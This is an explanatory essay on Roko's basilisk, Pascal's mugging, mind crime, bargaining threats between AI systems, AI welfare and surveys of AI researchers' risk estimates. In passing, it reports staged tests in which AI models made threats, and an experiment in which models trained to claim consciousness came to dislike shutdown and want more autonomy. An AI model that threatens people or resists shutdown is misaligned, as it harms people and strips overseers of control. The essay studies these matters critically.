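Yudkowsky made this point in his first, furious reply to Roko, saying the obvious solution was to accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He has since described a subtler version for ordinary bargaining. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split and otherwise get nothing. One demands $6, but the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second person accepts slightly less than five times in six, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average. The first person would therefore have done better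 to ask for $5, even though the unfair demand often succeeds.

The 2026 post objects that a person may learn about the argument too late to have committed herself to refusing. But the timing of her decision doesn't matter in the game. The AI gains from what she does for it, so it gains nothing by targeting a person who never helps, whether she is terrified or laughs at the idea.

A better objection is that other people might give in. Suppose the AI has to treat everyone alike and only two people in 100 give in. It gains 200 points from them and loses 98 by punishing the rest, so the threat benefits it overall, and people who refused suffer because others gave in. RationalWiki answers that an AI that could simulate somebody accurately could also tell that she would refuse, so it wouldn't have to treat everyone alike.

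The AI might still punish refusers to influence people who are undecided, as a gang burns down the shop of an owner who won't pay. But other shop owners can see the fire before they decide. The people the AI needs to frighten must choose long before the first punishment, when they can only guess whether it will happen.

According to the Alignment Forum article, decision theorists haven't formally shown which of the newer theories would leave an agent open to blackmail, or how to define a situation free of blackmail. An agent that can commit itself to keeping promises can presumably also commit itself to carrying out threats, even when doing so is against its interests. The game does show that the basilisk's threat depends on people giving in, and that they can refuse.

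### Whether people can predict the AI

In Newcomb's problem, an extremely capable being predicts an ordinary person. The basilisk argument also requires ordinary people to predict an extremely capable being, which is much harder. They would have to predict the AI well enough to tell whether it would carry out its threat.

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that if people today can't tell whether a future AI will punish them, they will behave the same way in either case. An AI that punishes therefore gets no more help than one that doesn't, and it also uses resources on the punishments. A blackmailing AI does best if people believe the threat and it never uses any resources to carry it out. Yudkowsky added that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even on purpose.

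The most serious problem with Roko's argument is that a person who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't simulating it. In the earlier example, Alice had Bob's complete code and was certain that he would exist. Nobody has the code of a future superintelligence, and people can't predict in detail what today's models will do even with their code. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that he would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to make such a deal.

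The 2026 post has a good reply. A person only needs to model the part of the AI's mind that decides whether to punish people, and the reasoning behind that decision fits in a paragraph. Similarly, a beginner who can't predict a chess program's next move can still predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen.

A beginner at chess knows the rules and can look at thousands of games, but nobody has seen a superintelligence decide whether to carry out an acausal threat. An AI could also follow the short piece of reasoning and still do something else. The post answers that if the AI can reject the reasoning, a person who found it convincing must have made a mistake. That seems right, but it supports the objection. The person cannot check whether she has made that mistake, so the AI cannot tell from her fear whether its real policy affected her.

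Two advanced AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, which would weaken this objection. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what might happen after advanced AI exists. That is a reasonable concern for people who study how AI systems will bargain, but it gives nobody a reason to send money to an AI that hasn't been built.

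### Copies and people who are still alive

Simulating the dead would require a great deal of information about them. A person's letters, photos and search history might be enough to imitate how she talked, but most of what was in her brain left no record. RationalWiki argues that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the physical process by which such traces disperse. The 2026 post proposes that the AI could instead simulate roughly average minds that had the same thoughts. That may be more feasible, but a person has less reason to think of a rougher copy as herself.

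Even a threat to punish an exact copy of someone might not influence that person. Yudkowsky believes that a person is a pattern of information, so that a perfect copy is as much the person as the original is. Many people would say the copy is somebody else, like an identical twin with the same memories. They might pity the copy but would have no selfish reason to fear its punishment, and an AI that knew this would gain less from making the threat.

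Defenders of the argument reply that an unselfish person might help in order to spare the copy, just as people pay ransoms for relatives. Another reply comes from a related thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong posted a few months before Roko, who didn't use the idea. Suppose an AI runs 999 exact copies of a person while she is deciding what to do. All 1,000 have the same experiences, so she should perhaps think there is only one chance in 1,000 that she is the original. The punishment would then threaten her directly, whatever she believes about copies.

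The best reply to the objections about simulation and identity is that the AI might arrive while the people it would punish are still alive. It would then need no simulations, and the question of identity wouldn't arise. Roko wrote about donors of his own time, some of whom could well live to see a superintelligence. The objections are therefore more convincing against the famous version of the basilisk, in which the AI punishes copies of the dead, than against the general idea. The general idea still has other problems, because punishing a living person can't change what she has already done, and she is no better at predicting a superintelligence than someone who died before it arrived.

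### AIs that would punish the opposite

The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because what they give up is small compared with an eternity in heaven or hell. The usual objection is that there could be many gods, including one who sends people to hell for believing out of calculation. Likewise, there could be many AIs. One might punish people who didn't help build it, and another might punish people who helped bring about the first. A benevolent AI might disapprove of anyone who funded an AI that tortures people. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself said in 2020 that his argument failed for this reason.

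The 2026 post argues in reply that the two cases differ because Pascal's possible gods are unlimited in number and nobody can say which are more likely, whereas people may build a superintelligence within a few decades. It also argues that rival AIs are likely to be good at cooperating, so they might agree on what to demand from humans instead of making opposite threats.

The reply has some force. If the threatened punishment is bad enough, the chances on each side cancel only if they are almost exactly equal. Suppose the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping is 10 in a billion, and the chance of one that punishes people for helping is 9 in a billion. Multiplying the difference of one in a billion by a punishment of a trillion points gives 1,000 points in favor of helping.

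But this calculation works only if somebody knows which of the two numbers is larger. If the order is reversed, the same arithmetic makes helping the dangerous choice. Nobody has evidence either way. The original basilisk is more famous because of what happened on a website in 2010, which isn't evidence of how AIs will behave. If rival AIs can cooperate as well as Raemon expects, they might also agree not to torture anybody. The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, thinks that dealings between distant civilizations would look more like a society with shared norms than like private bargains. Raemon worries that humans might be too simple for those norms to protect, just as our norms mostly don't protect animals, but indifference to humans isn't a reason to punish them.

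RationalWiki points out that an AI like the basilisk could never be sure its own world was real. Something more powerful might be simulating it too, to find out whether it would torture people.

The 2026 post also drops the idea that the AI is benevolent. Its basilisk is an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. This avoids Yudkowsky's point that a benevolent AI wouldn't use torture. But an AI that already exists can't make its own existence any more certain, so the argument must now assume that it would care about existing in other worlds and believe that torturing people here affects what happens there.

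LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why. The post's final argument is that this disagreement leaves the question open, but it doesn't, because Roko's argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Critics can disagree about which premise is the main problem and still be right that the argument fails. The premises that people can predict the AI's policy and that the AI would carry out the threat both fail on present evidence. The premise that people would change their conduct fails for anyone who declines to. The possibility of simulating people and the question of identity are unsettled, but settling them in Roko's favor wouldn't make the other premises true.

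Someone could still say that an argument with a tiny chance of being right deserves attention if the harm is large enough. Philosophers discuss how to treat such small probabilities under the name Pascal's mugging, and the question applies to many things besides AI.

### The ban

Roko's post said that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had already worried about the idea so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that superintelligences could only have a motive to carry out blackmail if people thought in enough detail about being blackmailed by them. He deleted the post and its comments within four hours. His notice said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that he hoped everything in it was false, but that the damage would be reason enough to remove it even then.

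In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. He was shocked that somebody who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had immediately published it. Yudkowsky was also afraid that an unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since nobody could benefit from reading about the idea. He called his outburst foolish and the deletion "a huge mistake".

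This is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that anybody knew enough to be in danger. But in the same comment he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do evil things, and he referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". Outsiders had reason to conclude that Yudkowsky took the basilisk seriously, but they were wrong to assume that he and everyone else on the site accepted Roko's argument.

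The ban on discussing the subject lasted until October 2015 and made things worse, because the deleted comments had contained many of the arguments against the basilisk, and people frightened by it had trouble finding them. Some wrote for help to the editors of RationalWiki, who eventually wrote their own article. One LessWrong user protested by threatening to send emails that might encourage harmful regulation, and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely, every time a moderator deleted a post. Yudkowsky didn't give in to this blackmail.

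Secrecy also made the idea more interesting. The name "basilisk" comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a look, through a 1988 story by David Langford in which certain images kill people who see them. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the idea in *Slate* under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He said that the basilisk was supposed to endanger only people who accepted the theories behind it, and that at least some LessWrong members accepted them. He also repeated a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism".

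Bensinger complained that Auerbach never said how many people on LessWrong believed in the basilisk, or whether any did. He also traced how the story changed as it spread. RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument people used to raise money for AI research, without naming anyone who had used it that way, and other sites repeated the claim. Business Insider told readers the moral was to help the robots. Bensinger blamed much of this on LessWrong's moderators, because the ban had kept users from explaining what they thought.

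### What LessWrong users believed

Commenters rejected Roko's argument when he posted it, and according to the Alignment Forum article, skepticism has probably grown since. Better evidence comes from a 2016 survey of people who read LessWrong or had moved from it to related blogs. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about whether the argument was correct, 1,055 said no. Another 339 said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Only 75, or about 5 percent, simply said yes, and eight of them had also said they didn't know what the thought experiment was.

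People chose whether to take the survey, so the figures may not represent every reader. Believers might also have been embarrassed to admit their belief. But the results would have to be very wrong to support the claim that the community endorsed the basilisk.

About a fifth of the survey's respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of these said they worry about everything. For most, the feeling passed quickly. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, 25 had worried for a week or more and eight for more than a month. Autistic people were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious, but people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely. The remark by Auerbach's friend therefore looks misplaced as well as unkind.

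The survey offers little support for the accusation that Yudkowsky's institute profited from fear. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely to donate to the institute, but people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate. The most common donation among those who had worried about it was $10. To avoid punishment by Roko's AI, they would have had to give everything they could spare, so they can't have taken the threat very seriously.

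The idea upset Roko too. A few months after the ban, he wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and he seems to have put his chance of serious harm at about 1 in 500. That is far too high for a risk he could justify only by argument, but his regret was evidently sincere.

In 2023 Raemon reported that about once a month a new LessWrong user was worried about the basilisk or something like it. Explanations rarely satisfied these users, because they could always think of another special case. He suspected that many were in a cycle of anxiety that more reasoning only made worse, and recommended sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the fear persisted, a therapist or psychiatrist. He also said he knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't worried about extortion.

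Not everyone is reassured. The 2026 post concludes that a rational person who had thought deeply about the basilisk would try to speed up AI. This is bad advice on the post's own terms, because giving in would make such threats worthwhile. LessWrong users voted the post down to −8.

### The basilisk outside LessWrong

The idea has lasted longer as a cultural reference than as an argument. A 2015 music video by the singer Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk, and three years later Elon Musk thought of the same pun and contacted her. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* used their relationship to explain Newcomb's problem. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, studied the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, in which people's commitments take a religious form outside any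 recognized faith.

Roko Mijic now worries about other things. According to Shapira, in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, he thinks AI alignment is easy, but that the conflict and chaos of building superintelligence could still destroy humanity, and that going without AI would be even more dangerous.

In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota is associated with the Zizians, a small group several of whose members have faced murder charges. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world, whereas Roko's AI would have punished her for not trying hard enough. Her post about this fear is poor evidence that it led anyone to violence.

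## When a risk without direct evidence deserves attention

Nobody has seen an AI wipe out humanity or punish simulated people. Yet people who work on extinction risk mostly reject the punishment scenario, known as Roko's basilisk. Even Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, rejects it. A critic could fairly ask whether they have a principled reason for treating the two risks differently.

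Whether a risk without direct evidence deserves attention has to depend on its probability and on whether anybody can tell which actions would lower that probability. The size of the harm can't distinguish extinction from the torture of billions of copies of people for eternity, because the torture would be at least as bad. The lack of a precedent can't either, since neither event has one.

### Multiplying harms by probabilities

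People usually compare uncertain harms by their expected value. If an action can lead to n outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values v₁ to vₙ, its expected value is:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. Leaving future generations aside, the expected loss is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million deaths. A program that cut the chance from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would save 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives in expectation. The program could be well worth paying for even though it would make no difference 999 times in 1,000.

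Suppose somebody describes a harm equal to 10³⁰ deaths (a one followed by 30 zeros) and gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ (one in a hundred billion billion). The expected loss is 10¹⁰, or ten billion deaths, which is 25 times the expected loss from AI in the first case. Based on expected loss alone, it seems we should drop everything else and work on this. But suppose the action meant to prevent the harm is equally likely to cause one just as large in some other way. The expected benefit is then 10¹⁰ − 10¹⁰ = 0, and we have no reason to act.

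The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the inputs differ greatly in quality. People can argue about whether 5 percent is too high by looking at what AI systems do and how well their developers control them. Nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁵, although the second would make the answer 100,000 times smaller.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this kind of problem in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponents. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

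Under a common formalization of Occam's razor, the number of threatened victims can grow faster than the threat's probability shrinks. A hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit a computer program needs to describe it, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. That is a severe penalty for ordinary claims, but a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the penalty is too small to offset the harm. Yudkowsky worried that, while a person would dismiss the threat and keep the five dollars, an AI that followed the formula literally might let such threats decide everything it did.

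*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he would lose only one, so he hands over the wallet. He may have erred by naming a probability before he heard the promise, because the mugger could then choose a reward large enough to outweigh it.

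### How to refuse the mugger

Almost everybody thinks Pascal should have kept his wallet. They disagree about why, and most of the explanations have a cost.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from October 2010, points out that a person who commits to ignoring all blackmail has nothing to fear from Yudkowsky's mugger. This is also the usual reply to the basilisk, but it doesn't help Pascal, because nobody is threatening him.

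In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have a stranger point out to Pascal that some other being might give him the same enormous reward for refusing the mugger. The mugger describes one remote possibility vividly and doesn't mention the opposite one. Hiller and Hasan also think a being able to give such a reward would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the mugger's demand for one is evidence that he's lying.

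Yudkowsky had doubted that the opposite possibilities would cancel exactly, and with numbers this large, any remaining difference would outweigh everything else. But the difference can't help Pascal decide unless he knows which side it favors, and the same problem arises with the AIs that might punish opposite behavior.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another answer. Very few people can ever decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so the probability that any particular person is in that position should shrink as the number grows. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the mugger tears open the sky and displays a giant image of himself at a keyboard, but a victim who reasons this way still doesn't believe the offer, because the starting probability was so low that no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome it. The same reasoning might also lead someone to reject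 a well-supported theory of physics because it implied that humanity could have a great many descendants. Yudkowsky still found no better rule than combining Hanson's penalty with the one for complexity.

Holden Karnofsky gave a more practical answer in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, which he co-founded. He thought we should give rough estimates of how much good an action does much less weight, in the same way that the website BeerAdvocate treats beers with few reviews. BeerAdvocate starts every beer with the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars each. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets a rating of only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

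Suppose we know from experience that the value of our actions is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. If the values and the error both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so a mugger who makes a wilder promise becomes less worth paying. (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics.) The result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. If a few actions are thousands of times more valuable than the rest, we will wrongly dismiss some of them by making this adjustment.

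The simplest answer is that some probabilities are too small to care about, as *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argued in 2015. But it is hard to set a threshold, because people can divide a risk into parts small enough to fall below it. In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Gregory Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and might well be injured over a lifetime of crossing roads.

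### Whether worrying about extinction is the same mistake

Some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugger's. In 2013, four years after he wrote the dialogue, Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. He concluded that even if this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Christian Tarsney quotes the argument in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) and says even hardened utilitarians may find it troubling. Karnofsky had already complained about people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, given "any imaginable probability of success".

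Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is a sequel in which the mugger uses research on existential risk. He meets Pascal's descendant in a pub and tells him that a plague is about to kill everyone, and that the brewery is developing the only vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one chance in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

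The mugger tells Pascal that everything he does carries a tiny risk of extinction. For instance, if he drives to a shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally far-fetched story about going to a different shop. The mugger says that the two stories needn't be equally likely, and that even the smallest difference determines where Pascal must shop. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help Pascal find out which shop is safer.

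Most people who work on AI risk reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström says he doesn't make arguments like Pascal's wager, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at roughly 10 percent. Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that a rule of taking large harms seriously could prohibit almost anything if people could claim any harm they liked. He doesn't think this matters for AI, where experts claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had started to use it for any proposal with high stakes, even when the probability wasn't low.

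This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a high chance of disaster isn't enough to justify spending money on it. Suppose an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to push it away with his mind in return for your wallet. You should keep your wallet, because paying him almost certainly won't prevent the impact. People who want money for work on AI risk therefore have to show that the work can help.

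Each person who works on reducing the risk of extinction may have only a small chance of helping. If it takes 10,000 people to cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, each person's average contribution is a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least one in a million, which is ten times higher. But he also says the probability only has to reach that threshold under some reasonable way of grouping people's actions, and the 10,000 people together have a one in 1,000 chance. Voters in a large election are in a similar position, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. It is harder to tell whether the work really reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody has measured.

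### Tests for a speculative risk

None of these writers offers a complete test for telling a serious risk from a mugging. Taken together, their arguments suggest four things to look for:

1. A mechanism whose steps people can check separately.
2. Evidence from existing systems that some of the steps can happen.
3. A probability that still favors acting after we count the opposite possibilities.
4. An action that would reduce the harm.

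A risk can pass all four before the disaster has happened. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned that freezing weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They had no large statistical trial, but they knew how the seals worked, and seals from earlier flights had come back damaged. Nobody had reason to think that waiting for a warmer day was just as likely to destroy the shuttle. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

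Loss of control passes this test less clearly. Researchers can study the steps in the argument for this risk one at a time, and the incidents of 2026 showed some of the early steps on a small scale. The later steps, such as AI systems defeating everyone who tries to stop them, are still supported only by argument. Safety work could also make the risk worse. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product, which may attract investment and speed up the race to build more powerful systems. People in the field disagree about which projects do more harm than good, but they can look for evidence. Some precautions, such as disconnecting hacking tests from the internet, make sense even if extinction is very unlikely.

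The basilisk deserves much less attention. The main steps of the argument for it don't hold up on present evidence, an AI that punishes people for the opposite behavior is about as plausible, and giving in to such threats would only make them worth making.

Sanjay, a commenter on Lewis's essay, offers a quick check for opposite possibilities, which is whether the same reasoning supports an incompatible action equally well. He invents goblins who will make everyone suffer for a googolplex years unless people send him 90 percent of their income. The harm is larger than anything in Roko's post, but there's no reason to think that paying him would keep the goblins away rather than attract them.

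Another commenter recommends considering how quickly an estimate falls. Suppose a critic needs one minute to argue a probability down from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and another minute to get it to 0.01 percent. If she has five more equally good arguments, it would be a mistake to stop at 0.01 percent and multiply that by the size of the harm.

### Mind crime

Simulated minds also raise a concern separate from the basilisk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. A superintelligence might predict how people will react to something by simulating a great many people in detail, experimenting on them, and deleting them afterward, much as a laboratory kills its rats at the end of a study. If the simulated people had experiences, the AI could hurt more people than have ever lived without anyone outside the computer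 noticing.

This assumes much less than Roko's argument. The AI doesn't have to influence the past, and nobody has to predict what it will do. It harms the simulated people because they are useful for research. Bostrom also mentioned that an AI could blackmail outsiders by threatening to mistreat simulated people they cared about. That would be ordinary blackmail, since the AI could send the outsiders a message and wait for their answer.

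Some of the steps are easy to believe. Predicting people is useful, and social scientists already use language models to imitate survey respondents. These imitations are very far from detailed copies of a brain, so they are weak evidence that anyone will make such copies. The biggest uncertainty is whether a computation can have experiences, which philosophers have debated for decades without settling.

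People could take precautions against mind crime. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would run on a simulation before starting it. The test could reject many harmless programs by mistake, but it must never approve one that is a person. Nobody knows how to write such a test for complicated simulations, but developers can already apply the same caution by choosing a cruder simulation whenever it is good enough. This could make their results less accurate, but it is hard to see how it would make mind crime more likely.

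### Threats between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, studies how to prevent s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Mind crime could be one of these if it happened often enough. Much of the center's work is about conflict between advanced AI systems that act for different people, companies or governments. In such a conflict, one system might threaten to cause suffering because its opponent wants to prevent it.

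Such threats don't need acausal reasoning, because the two systems exist at the same time and can talk to each other. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs make threats like this all the time and sometimes carry them out. Anthropic's staged tests showed that present systems can at least make threats. We don't know whether future systems would ever threaten simulated minds, but research on bargaining would be useful even if they only threatened real targets, such as hospitals.

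One proposal from this research is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers pick a worthless goal, such as keeping a pattern of ones and zeros off a particular hard disk, and make the AI care about it exactly as much as it cares about the people a blackmailer might hurt. The blackmailer can then threaten to write the pattern to the disk, and the AI will give in as often as it would have before.

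Suppose an AI faces 100 threats, and in one case negotiations break down and the blackmailer carries out the threat, causing 1,000 units of suffering. If the AI has a surrogate goal of preventing a meaningless pattern from being written to a disk, the blackmailer can threaten to write that pattern instead, and nobody suffers if the threat is carried out. The blackmailer loses nothing by making the harmless threat, because it works equally well.

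This is clever, but it would be hard to get right. If the AI cared slightly less about the pattern than about people, blackmailers would go back to threatening people, and if it cared slightly more, it would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Blackmailers would also have to know about the surrogate goal and believe it was real. Researchers can test some of this now by having AI agents bargain over harmless things.

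*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers a different defense, in which an AI changes its own goals so that it no longer benefits from giving in to a mugger. A mugger who knew this would have no reason to threaten the AI. But developers generally don't want AI systems to rewrite their own goals, even for a good reason, because the new goals might be worse in some other way.

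### AI welfare research

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what to do if they might. In 2025 Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its documentation for Claude Opus 4. It later let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a precaution with few drawbacks in case model welfare matters, and cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that precautions should be proportionate to the probability. Researchers at New York University and the AI welfare organization Eleos AI Research have since written *Studying AI welfare empirically*, a report cited in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026).

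The evidence is hard to interpret because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. A model can therefore describe feelings whether or not it has any. To address this, researchers have tried to check what models say about themselves against what happens inside them. One such study is *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), whose title states its result.

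The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences that weren't in the training data, including a dislike of being shut down and a desire for more autonomy. This result is one reason not to treat a model's objection to shutdown as good evidence that it has experiences. It also matters for loss of control, because it suggests that what a company teaches a model to say about itself can change the model's other preferences.

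*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that researchers first have to decide which entity associated with a language model might have experiences, such as the model itself or each separate conversation. If it were each conversation, there could be billions of possible subjects, so the choice greatly affects any calculation of expected harm.

Unlike with sanjay's goblins, people can study the opposite risk in AI welfare, which is wrongly believing that AI is conscious. This is the neuroscientist Anil Seth's main concern. People who believe it might waste resources on AI's welfare, become distressed or easier to exploit, and resist efforts to control AI for safety's sake. These risks are serious, but they don't simply cancel the risk of mistreating a conscious system, because their size depends heavily on which precaution people take. If models feel nothing, letting them end abusive conversations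 would do little harm. Giving them a right to refuse shutdown would be far more dangerous, because people would give up a way to stop a harmful system without preventing any suffering.

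## How seriously each concern is taken

In 2023 the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 percent. A year later, a team in London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 percent named existential risk. People who fear extinction like to quote the first number, while those who think the fear is overblown prefer the second. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

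### What AI researchers worry about

The 5 percent comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the participants rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79 percent for manipulation of public opinion, and 73 percent both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was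 outside the top five, though for each of the eleven developments, more than 30 percent of researchers thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

AI Impacts also asked the participants to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. About 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

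The 3 percent comes from a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. Of these, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk got 3.4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the focus on distant, speculative risks in AI safety.

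A low figure for existential risk on the UCL question can't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because the question doesn't specify whether to name the most likely danger or to weigh dangers by how many people they would kill. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and is almost sure that deepfakes will mislead voters. None of them would name extinction if they chose the most likely danger, but all of them would if they weighed dangers by the number of deaths.

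Grace and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the AI Impacts question about concern, which is that people may call something concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. A researcher could choose "substantial" for deepfakes because they are already widespread, and for AI-assisted dictatorship because it would be terrible if it happened. So the 86 and 73 percent figures don't show that researchers consider deepfakes worse than dictatorship.

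The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with some answers in more than one. Alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) were separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives 12 percent, slightly more than the largest single category. That overestimates how many people fear losing control of AI, because some answers count twice and a worry about alignment needn't involve a disaster, but 3.4 percent is probably too low. Combining categories also raises the figure for worries about how people use AI, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

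### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of its extinction question. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its median answer was 5 percent. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. The two medians can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual researcher was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

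The same researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems have already solved some of those problems. For these reasons, we shouldn't put much weight on the exact value of anyone's 5 percent estimate.

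An experiment from another project raises a more serious doubt about such estimates. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely extinction from AI was. The estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question first gave examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Perhaps people who say "5 percent" only mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She argues that a researcher who really believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and many wrote 10 or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so might be expected to notice the mistake, also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

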